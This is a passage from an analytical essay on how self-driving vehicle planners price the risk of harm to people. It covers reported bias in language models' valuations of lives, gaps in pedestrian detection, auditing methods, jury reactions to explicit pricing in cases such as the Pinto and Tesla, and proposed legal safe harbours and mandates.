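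A neutral option does not solve the problem for a planner, because a vehicle has to act. If it breaks every tie in the same direction, the same people bear the risk each time. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings rather than calculating exchange rates, so they did not test the ten-to-one figure. Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives, which should help distinguish a habit of breaking ties one way from a preference strong enough to sacrifice nine people for one.

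The wording of their question is a more serious weakness. They ask the model which of two states of the world it would prefer, without saying that choosing one rescue means the people in the other die, so a model could treat the options as two pieces of news. A critic who reran the released code with both consequences stated found that GPT-4o's exchange rate fell from about 6 American lives for each Japanese life to about 1.7. In reply, the study's first author said that letting models reason before they answer also brings the rates much closer to one.

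A later version of the study reports that the rankings are stable across seven languages, several ways of labelling the options, and typing errors. This suggests that the answers aren't random, but their meaning is still unclear because the question is ambiguous. Another independent rerun found unequal valuations in most of the newer models it tested. One model ranked "undocumented immigrants" at the top of a list of immigrant groups and "illegal aliens" near the bottom, although both phrases describe the same people.

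The evidence shows only that language models can give unequal answers about whose life to save, and that the size of the inequality depends heavily on wording and format. The experiments did not test a vehicle's planner, so the ten-to-one ratio is not a sound basis for forecasting road deaths. But much smaller distortions would matter. With a uniform price of $5 million, if a language model lowered the weight on street A by just over 10 percent, perhaps because the map described it as a deprived area, the vehicles there would return to full speed.

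### People the sensors miss

Unequal treatment can also begin before the planner applies any price, if the car fails to notice some people. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that leading detection software performed clearly worse on children. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors and reported a 20.14 percent higher miss rate for children than for adults. All eight did significantly worse on children. Average miss rates were similar for women and men, and for people with darker and lighter skin.

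Size explains at least part of the gap, because children take up less of the image, as do the pedestrians the detectors miss. These tests score software on individual images, whereas a working vehicle captures a person over many frames and often has radar or laser sensors too. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a particular robotaxi fails to detect a child. Detection rates that are similar on average across skin tones may still differ for an individual detector or in particular conditions, such as poor light.

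Raising the harm price does not protect a person the car has not detected. Suppose the car detects an adult in time on 98 of 100 approaches and a child on 96. On the four approaches where it misses the child, the planner multiplies the harm price by a probability of zero, so the result is zero whether the price is $10 million or $20 million. The planner can still protect the child if its risk estimate for the street includes people the sensors have not detected. For example, it can slow the car near a school where children often cross, before any sensor detects one.

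### Comparing predicted risk with crashes

An auditor can check a developer's risk estimates by logging every prediction and comparing the total with the injuries that follow. If the planner predicted 50 injuries over a period and 80 people were hurt, its estimates were probably too low. The auditor can detect this error without knowing whether it came from a choice of model that favors the developer, a short prediction horizon or poor detection of children.

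The method needs many crashes, and it reveals only the risk of what the vehicles actually did. The table shows two ways to get the false reduction of 4.4 in 100,000 on street A. Its figures are the chances of a death per day, out of 10,000.

| | Risk at full speed | Risk when slowed | Reduction from slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Developer understates the danger of driving fast | 1.44 | 1 | 0.44 |
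| Developer overstates the danger of driving slowly | 2 | 1.56 | 0.44 |

Suppose the operator drives at full speed on a hundred such streets. On average, about 7.3 people would die each year, while a developer that understated the danger of driving fast would have predicted 5.3. Even if 5.3 were the true average, the chance of seven or more deaths in a year would be more than one in four. An auditor who accepts a 5 percent chance of a false accusation would need about nine years of data to have an 80 percent chance of catching the error.

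An auditor could detect the understatement much sooner from injuries than from deaths. If fifty people are hurt for every one killed, and the developer understates both risks in the same proportion, about nine weeks of data would be enough. The auditor would have to allow for unreported crashes.

An auditor could not detect that a developer had overstated the danger of driving slowly from any amount of full-speed driving data. The developer's prediction for full speed is correct, and the vehicles never slow down, so there is no slow-driving data to check the false figure against. The auditor would have to make the vehicles slow down on randomly chosen days and compare the results.

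Errors can also cancel out in a total. If the vehicles drive at full speed on both streets, the true figure is 2 deaths in 10,000 days on each. A developer could predict 1.44 on street A and 2.56 on street B, and the total would be correct even though the planner underestimates the danger on street A. The auditor therefore has to compare predictions with crashes separately for each kind of neighbourhood, which leaves fewer crashes in each comparison. Accurate predictions also give no information about the harm price.

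### Changing only the victim's apparent income

An auditor can look for unequal prices with the same kind of simulated test used for a learned planner, changing only how rich the people nearby appear to be. The test varies their clothes, the parked cars, the house fronts and the map's description of the neighbourhood, but keeps everyone's position, size and movement the same. If the car then leaves less room or brakes later, it is responding to apparent income. A simulator can repeat the comparison thousands of times, so the auditor can detect small differences without waiting for real injuries.

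Researchers already audit language models in this way. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) varies a patient's race and sex while keeping every other word of the case the same. It also tests indirect cues, which may reveal a disparity that explicit labels mask. An audit of a planner needs both kinds of cue, because a developer that expects auditors to change an income field can delete it, while the postcode and the parked cars still carry much of the same information.

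Passing a bias test for one characteristic is weak evidence that a model would pass for others. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), which compared eleven language models, Claude's responses shifted nearly three times as much with a person's religious appearance as with gender, and almost six times as much as with race. Results also vary between models. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) tested models on moral dilemmas that stated a person's ethnicity directly. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed bias against Hispanic people more often than in their favour, by 15.8 percentage points, while Gemma-2-9B-IT showed no bias either way for any group. An auditor therefore has to test each characteristic separately, and repeat the tests whenever the developer replaces the model.

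A test that changes apparent income cannot detect a price that is too low for everybody. A planner would pass if it valued every death at $1, halved every risk estimate, or overlooked children on both streets equally often. The test also removes physical differences between real streets, such as broken street lights, that may put poorer residents in more danger.

The operator whose dispatch software doubled the traffic on street A would pass both checks. Its risk estimates for each trip are accurate, and its vehicles treat rich and poor pedestrians alike. To find the problem, an auditor would have to count the vehicles the operator sends down each street and ask how it chose the routes.

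## Would developers adopt a price above what they pay?

An operator has a motive to understate risks, or to send extra vehicles down street A, because a uniform price costs it money there. At a harm price of $10 million, slowing on street A costs the operator $250 a day more than it saves in damages, again assuming it pays every award in full. The higher price costs nothing on street B, where the vehicles already slow down.

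The same is true of any precaution. Suppose a precaution costs *B* a day and lowers the daily chance of a death by *d*. If *E* is the operator's legal exposure for a death and *H* is the higher harm price, the price changes the planner's choice only when

*dE* < *B* < *dH*

and the operator then loses *B* − *dE* a day. If the precaution cost less than *dE*, the operator would have taken it anyway to save on damages. Every precaution that the higher price adds therefore loses the operator money. The loss can reach *d*(*H* − *E*), which is $800 a day on street A and $400 on street B, so the price is potentially most expensive where damages protect people least.

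The usual discounts make the loss larger. If the operator expects to pay only $600,000 for a death on street A and $1.8 million for one on street B, slowing saves it $60 a day on street A and $180 on street B. The vehicles would not slow on either street without the higher price, so adopting it costs the operator $390 a day on street A and $270 on street B. Each year, an operator with a hundred streets of each kind would lose about $24 million and prevent about seven deaths.

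A profit-maximizing firm would accept such a loss only if a death cost it enough in other ways. When the operator pays awards in full, slowing on street A becomes profitable once each death costs the operator another $2.5 million in lost customers, suspended permits or punitive damages. With the discounts, the extra cost must reach $3.9 million on street A and $2.7 million on street B. Whether developers would adopt the price voluntarily depends largely on whether these other costs are that high and whether the price adds to them.

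### The Pinto and the Malibu

A company that writes down a price for a death must expect that a jury may read it. *Pricing Lives*, a Cato Institute review of a book by Viscusi, tells the familiar story of the Ford Pinto, in which the trial exposed Ford's $200,000 price for a death and the $11 design change it had rejected.

The trial behind this story, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, went differently. In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. An appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981.

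Ford's comparison of $137 million in costs with $49.5 million in benefits concerned fuel leaks when vehicles roll over, not this kind of crash. Ford had prepared it for the federal safety regulator, which was considering a rule on such leaks, and it covered about 12.5 million cars and light trucks of all makes. The jurors heard that inexpensive changes would have made the Pinto's fuel tank safer, but the trial judge kept the comparison out of evidence, so their verdict can't be read as a response to the $200,000 figure.

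The figure's origin is also disputed. According to the Cato Institute's review, Ford took it from damages in wrongful-death cases. But the regulator had published an almost identical estimate of what a traffic death cost society. If Ford was following the regulator, using an official number did not protect its reputation.

*Anderson v. General Motors* is better evidence that juries punish explicit pricing. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages over severe burns to the passengers of a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu, then the largest punitive award in a personal injury case. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), Viscusi attributes the award partly to GM's explicit analysis of fire risks and the cost of design changes, in which Ivey had priced fire prevention at $2.20 a car. The trial judge later reduced the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion.

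We can't tell from one verdict how much the company's analysis influenced the jurors, because they also saw badly burned children and a fuel tank close to the rear bumper. To isolate the effect of the analysis, a researcher has to show different people the same accident and change only the analysis.

### Mock jurors and the higher value of life

Viscusi did this with almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Each considered a car accident and decided whether the company should pay punitive damages, and how much. The scenarios differed in whether the company had analysed the risk beforehand and what kind of analysis it had done.

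Even a sound comparison of costs and benefits did not make a company less likely to face punitive damages, and analysing the trade-off at all made them more frequent. *Corporate Risk Analysis* reports that the penalty rose when the company followed government procedures and used a higher value of life. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, in which a number pulls people's own estimates towards it. Someone who wants to teach a company a lesson may feel that the penalty has to exceed the price the company put on a life, and so set a higher penalty for a company that used $10 million than for one that used $2 million.

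MacCoun replied in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that this finding should surprise nobody after the controversy over the Pinto. In *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi reports another experiment in which mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost. The size of the award depended on how the company's economic analysis was presented at trial, so a good defence lawyer might reduce the effect.

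These experiments are a serious warning to any developer thinking of adopting the value of a statistical life, but the mock jurors judged a company that had weighed a safety measure against its cost and then had an accident. On street A, by contrast, the operator with the higher price has slowed its vehicles even though the damages it owed gave it no reason to. Its lawyer can tell the jury that the company valued every life equally and spent more on safety than its finances justified. The experiments do not test how jurors would respond to that argument. They also used individuals considering a hypothetical case, whereas real jurors deliberate together after hearing from both sides.

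Companies may already have learned to avoid the problem by not doing the analysis. The Cato Institute review suggests that corporate risk analysis was arguably more advanced in the days of the Pinto than when GM was deciding what to do about its faulty ignition switches. Viscusi blames the courts' hostility to such analyses for GM's failure to think systematically about safety. A planner's developer could likewise train its system on recorded driving and never write down a harm price. The planner would still trade safety against time at some rate, but there would be no number for a plaintiff's lawyer to show a jury or for an auditor to check.

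### When punishment depends on the price

If juries punish a company for the price its planner puts on harm, basing that price on the company's legal exposure is circular, because the price can change the exposure. Lemley and Casey warn of a feedback loop in which trying to price harm changes how the jury sees the robot's responsibility, and they call the problem recursive when a jury punishes a robot precisely for calculating how many people it may kill. They cite Bryant Walker Smith's *The Trolley and the Pinto* (2017) on how juries may react to explicit trade-offs between safety and human lives.

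A little algebra shows the loop. Suppose the operator's exposure without punitive damages is *E*, a fraction *q* of deaths lead to punitive damages, and those damages are *k* times the harm price *h*. A planner that copies its full expected payment needs a price that satisfies

*h* = *E* + *qkh*, or *h* = *E* / (1 − *qk*)

On street A, *E* is $2 million. If one death in ten leads to punitive damages of twice the harm price, *h* is $2.5 million. If the damages are five times the harm price, *h* is $4 million. If they are ten or more times the harm price, the planner's price depends more on the jury's anger than on the harm, and no price satisfies the equation because each increase in the price raises the expected award by at least as much.

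A uniform price breaks the loop inside the planner because the developer sets it without regard to what juries award, but the operator still has to pay those awards. The table compares two operators on street A, assuming that one death in ten leads to punitive damages of twice the harm price. The daily chance of a death is 2 in 10,000 at full speed and 1 in 10,000 when the vehicles slow down.

| Daily cost to the operator | Harm price of $2 million, full speed | Harm price of $10 million, slow |
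|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | $0 | $450 |
| Expected compensation | $400 | $200 |
| Expected punitive damages | $80 | $200 |
| Total | $480 | $850 |

The more careful operator kills half as many people but expects to pay more than twice as much in punitive damages. Adopting the higher price now costs it $370 a day instead of $250.

The assumption that punitive damages are always twice the harm price may instead understate what the first operator would pay. A plaintiff's lawyer who obtained that operator's code could tell the jury that the company valued her client's life at a third of a life across town, because people there earned more. That would probably anger jurors more than a high price applied equally. If one in ten juries would award $22.5 million or more against the first operator, the second would have the lower total cost. Which operator pays less therefore depends on whether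 the lawyer finds the price in the code and how the jury reacts to unequal prices. A mock-jury experiment could test that reaction fairly cheaply.

To deal with the feedback loop, Lemley and Casey would take remedies away from juries in some cases, or closely limit what juries can order and why. Changing who decides might help. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* compared almost 500 potential jurors with a sample of state judges. The jurors made especially large errors about unlikely accidents with large losses, the kind a planner mostly deals with. The judges made fewer errors about risk and were less inclined to think that a company should eliminate it entirely.

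### How judges treat self-driving cars

Judges have biases too, though, and some of these raise an operator's exposure to liability. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, gave hypothetical cases to 967 judges attending education conferences, mostly American trial judges. In each case, a taxi hit a pedestrian after glare from a mirrored building confused either a human driver or a self-driving taxi's sensors. The same company owned both kinds of taxi, and the judges read that their accident rates were similar.

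In one experiment, 531 judges divided the fault between a taxi and a pedestrian who was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. On average, they assigned the taxi 52 percent of the fault when it was self-driving and 43 percent when a human drove it. Under the rules in their states, the pedestrian could recover damages only if the taxi bore at least half the fault. Of the judges who considered the self-driving taxi, 67 percent assigned it at least that much, compared with 51 percent of those who considered the human-driven one.

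In the other experiment, 436 judges set damages for the pain and suffering of a pedestrian hit by a taxi in a crosswalk. The taxi company had accepted full liability and the two sides had settled medical costs and lost wages, so only the injury should have affected the award. The judges awarded an average of $330,000 when the taxi was self-driving and $256,000 when a human was driving.

This second result is less secure. A few very large awards influenced both averages, and the median was $100,000 in both groups. The groups differed most clearly in the share of judges who awarded nothing, which was 13 percent for the human driver and 6 percent for the self-driving taxi. A statistical test that allowed for the skewed awards did find a significant effect. More than a fifth of the judges declined to name a sum, many because they wanted more information.

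Rachlinski and Wistrich interpret both results as bias. They accept that some judges in the fault experiment may reasonably have expected more of a machine. They also think the effect might fade as self-driving cars become familiar.

If this bias lasts, it will give developers slightly more reason to be careful, but far less than is needed to protect the people on street A. Suppose it raises the non-economic part of each award by 29 percent, as the averages suggest, and raises the share of claims that succeed from 75 to 98 percent, about the increase found in the fault experiment. With the other discounts unchanged, exposure rises from $600,000 to about $850,000 on street A and from $1.8 million to about $2.4 million on street B. Slowing down becomes worthwhile only at $4.5 million, so a planner that uses exposure as its price on harm would still drive at full speed on both streets.

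None of these judges learned how the taxi's software weighed harm against time, so the experiments do not test their reaction to a harm price. Research that Rachlinski and Wistrich review suggests they might be hostile to one. People were especially averse to cars that appeared to make choices about risk. In one experiment, participants thought it right to swerve and kill one person to save five, whether a human or an automated system was driving. But related research found that people held an automated system more responsible than a human for that choice. In another study, participants were more likely to call the swerve moral when a human made the decision than when an automated vehicle did.

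### What a death costs besides compensation

Punitive damages can be large even when a company has not put a written price on life. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami decided *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a car that was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when it ran off the end of a road and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides and badly injured her boyfriend. The jury held Tesla one-third responsible and told it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla contested the verdict.

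The dispute was over how Tesla had designed and promoted Autopilot, and the driver admitted that he had been reaching for his phone, so the case is weak evidence of how juries would treat a harm price. The award is relevant here because of its size. If an operator expected one death in eighty on street A to lead to $200 million in punitive damages, its exposure per death there would rise by $2.5 million, to $4.5 million, and slowing down would pay for itself. If it expected such an award after only one death in a thousand, its exposure would rise by $200,000 and the vehicles would continue at full speed.

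No operator has enough cases to know which of these rates is right, and the damages may be reduced on appeal or replaced by a settlement. A cautious company might slow down because it fears a large verdict, while another might treat such verdicts as too rare to plan for, particularly if it could go bankrupt before paying one.

Damage to a developer's reputation can cost more than a lawsuit, and $2.5 million for each death prevented is little compared with the loss of a business. Rachlinski and Wistrich quote an engineer who warned in 2018 that a crash caused by an automated car could shut down the whole industry. Something similar happened to one company, Cruise, a robotaxi business owned by General Motors. In October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after a human driver had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within the month,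 partly because officials believed the company had misrepresented what happened, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

But this gives a developer a reason to avoid the deaths that attract attention, which is not the same as treating people equally. If newspapers and officials give less attention to a death on street A, adding reputational costs to the planner's price will preserve the inequality or even increase it. Customers also can't easily reward a developer for using a good harm price. Lemley and Casey point out that companies keep almost exclusive control of their software and data, so outsiders can rarely work out why a machine made a particular decision. A customer whose delivery is late cannot tell that the van slowed down on a poor street.

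Insurers add little extra pressure to slow down. A liability insurer bases its premium on the claims it expects to pay, so on street A it would reduce the premium by about $200 a day if the vehicles slowed, which is what the operator would save without insurance. It might demand more caution if it feared a verdict like the one against Tesla, but not because it valued the residents' lives above their awards.

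Competition to reach the market first, however, gives developers a reason not to adopt a higher price. Lemley and Casey note that a company may accept the risk of injuring people to get ahead of its rivals and capture a market for the long term. An operator that expects to dominate a city in five years could easily regard a few years of fast driving on street A as a reasonable investment.

### Buyers and rivals

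Developers that sell cars to private buyers could also lose sales if their cars would sacrifice passengers to save a larger number of people. In six online surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, discussed in Naked Capitalism's *Self-Driving Cars* (2016), participants approved of such cars and wanted others to buy them, but preferred for themselves a car that protected its passengers at all costs. They also disapproved of a law requiring cars to sacrifice passengers in this way, and were less willing to buy a self-driving car under such a law. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that the law might lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology.

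Lemley and Casey describe how car owners' preferences could defeat a harm price. Even if a designer balances everyone's risk properly, an owner may prefer a car that protects its passengers at the expense of pedestrians, and a manufacturer may supply one to win the sale. They also mention that a company's public image could suffer if its cars ran over children, which could hurt sales.

The surveys are weaker evidence about ordinary driving than about emergencies, because respondents had to imagine their own car killing them, whereas a uniform price would mostly make passengers arrive a little later. When Tolksdorf and colleagues made a simulated planner count everyone's risk, the car's own risk cost rose by less than a tenth. The delivery vans on street A carry no passengers, so a careful planner wouldn't endanger the operator's customers, though they may object to the delivery charge.

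The $250 daily loss comes to about 63 cents for each of the 400 trips. A rival that sets its price on harm at its legal exposure can undercut the careful operator by that amount on street A, but not on street B, where both companies slow down. If 40 percent of the deliveries on street A move to the rival and risk is proportional to traffic, 40 percent of the safety benefit disappears. If all of them move, the street is as dangerous as it was before the careful operator adopted its higher price. This competition can erase the benefit, but it can make the street more dangerous than before only if customers switch to human drivers, who are more dangerous than either company's vehicles.

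The careful operator could hide much of the loss by spreading it over the whole city. If streets like A account for one trip in ten, it would need to add only 6 cents to the price of every delivery. The rival could still take business on street A by charging less there, but many companies charge one price across a city because customers dislike complicated charges. A company with loyal customers or a temporary lead could afford this for years, but one that is losing money and about to ask investors for more probably could not.

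No developer seems to have published the harm price its planner uses. Developers may fear how juries would react, and some may have no single number to publish. Secrecy also makes a voluntary price easier to abandon, because an engineer can quickly cut it from $10 million to $5 million without anyone outside the company knowing. If the price were public, lowering it would be embarrassing and might expose the company to claims that it had misled the public. A developer that intends to keep its promise therefore has a reason to publish, provided the price does not also become evidence against it.

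### Prices that companies charge themselves

Many companies already use a price above what the law makes them pay, but for carbon emissions rather than deaths. This internal carbon price can be a shadow price, which a company includes when it compares investments, although no money changes hands. That is very close to internal decoupling. The carbon price can also be an internal fee that each department pays according to its emissions, like the one Microsoft has charged its divisions since 2012.

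A fee may change behaviour more reliably, because managers see it in their budgets. Yale University charged some of its campus buildings a fee, and they used less energy than buildings that were not charged. A shadow price has an effect only if it changes a decision, and a company can announce one that is too low to do that or apply it only to projects it had already chosen. To check whether the price had an effect, an outsider would need a list of the decisions it changed. For a planner, this would be a list of the streets where vehicles slow down when the price is $10 million but would not if the price were the company's legal exposure.

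A high carbon price is easier to adopt than a high harm price in several respects. A company can calculate most of its emissions from fuel and electricity bills, while a harm price depends on probability estimates that its own engineers control. Using less energy also cuts the bills, whereas the careful operator on street A gets back less than half of what it spends. Governments may eventually tax emissions, so a high carbon price can prepare a company for costs it expects later. An operator has a similar reason to adopt a high harm price only if it expects larger awards or a legal minimum.

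The comparison suggests that a developer could keep a harm price in use by giving the team responsible for delivery times an allowance of $450 a day for each street where the price requires slowing. The money would come from a central safety budget. The company would still lose the same amount, but following its policy would no longer make the engineers miss their targets.

### Voluntary prices, safe harbours and mandates

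A legislature could reduce the cost of adopting a higher price or require one. A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some kinds of liability if it meets stated conditions. Viscusi's proposal to protect companies that use the government's value of life is one example. The table compares operators under different arrangements on street A with one that prices a death at $2 million, drives at full speed and expects to lose $480 a day. The assumptions about punitive damages are the same as before.

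| Rule for an operator using $10 million | Daily cost to that operator | Difference from the $2 million operator |
|---|---|---|
| No special rule (voluntary price) | $850 | $370 more |
| Safe harbour from punitive damages | $650 | $170 more |
| Safe harbour from all damages | $450 | $30 less |
| Mandatory price | $850 | The $2 million price is illegal |

Protection from punitive damages removes more than half of the extra cost, but a firm that cares only about profit would still refuse the higher price. Protection from all damages makes adoption barely profitable, because the operator would pay the family on street A nothing. That would sacrifice the individualized damages that internal decoupling was supposed to preserve, unless a public fund or compulsory insurance paid the family instead. Lemley and Casey consider denying liability for crashes when an automated vehicle is safer overall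 than the human standard, but doubt that leaving injured people without any remedy makes sense.

They are more sympathetic to comparing robots with one another. They argue that ordinary negligence law gives companies little reason to keep improving because it measures conduct against what other people do, which changes slowly. A law could instead offer a safe harbour to vehicles significantly safer than average, or shut down the worst 10 percent of robots in a category each year. The threat of a shutdown would easily outweigh $250 a day. But an operator could have an excellent average safety record while neglecting street A, so the law would have to compare safety in poor neighbourhoods separately.

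Lemley and Casey also describe a milder scheme by Omri Rachum-Twaig, in which a company faces ordinary tort law if it follows certain regulatory rules and is automatically liable if it breaks them. If the rules included a uniform price, an operator that broke them on street A would lose every claim instead of three in four, and its exposure after the other discounts would rise from $600,000 to $800,000. That increase is too small to make the operator comply, because automatic liability is a weak penalty when awards are small, and small awards are why the vehicles neglect street A.

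The history of car safety favours a mandate. In a 2015 interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business, a researcher recalled that carmakers did not supply seatbelts until the law required them to, and that people did not wear them until the law required that too, although belts save lives at very little cost. Volvo was an exception, and began fitting three-point belts in 1959. If most companies would not voluntarily supply a device that protects their own customers, they are even less likely to adopt a harm price that mainly protects strangers.

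According to the same interview, liability has encouraged carmakers to install automated safety features, but the system punishes harmful actions more severely than failures to act. This is a particular problem for setting a price, because a company that never chose a number has at worst failed to act, while one that chose $10 million has to defend that number in court.

A mandatory price would remove much of that difficulty, since the company could say that the law set the number. Viscusi's mock jurors gave no credit for following government procedures, so the statute should also bar plaintiffs from using the required price as evidence of indifference to life. Plaintiffs could still show that the company had used a lower price. Rivals would all have to slow down on street A, and the $450 would add about $1.13 to the cost of each trip there, before any saving in damages. But human-driven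 vans would become relatively cheaper, so the legislature would have to monitor how many customers went back to them.

A city that can license driverless fleets does not have to wait for national legislation. It can require operators to use the higher price as a condition of operating anywhere in the city, including on the profitable streets. Complying would cost an operator with a hundred streets like street A about $9.1 million a year, or $13.5 million if juries punish it for using the price, as the table assumes. If the right to serve the whole city is worth more than that, the operator will accept the condition for purely commercial reasons, and it will then have the same motive as any other operator to understate the risk.
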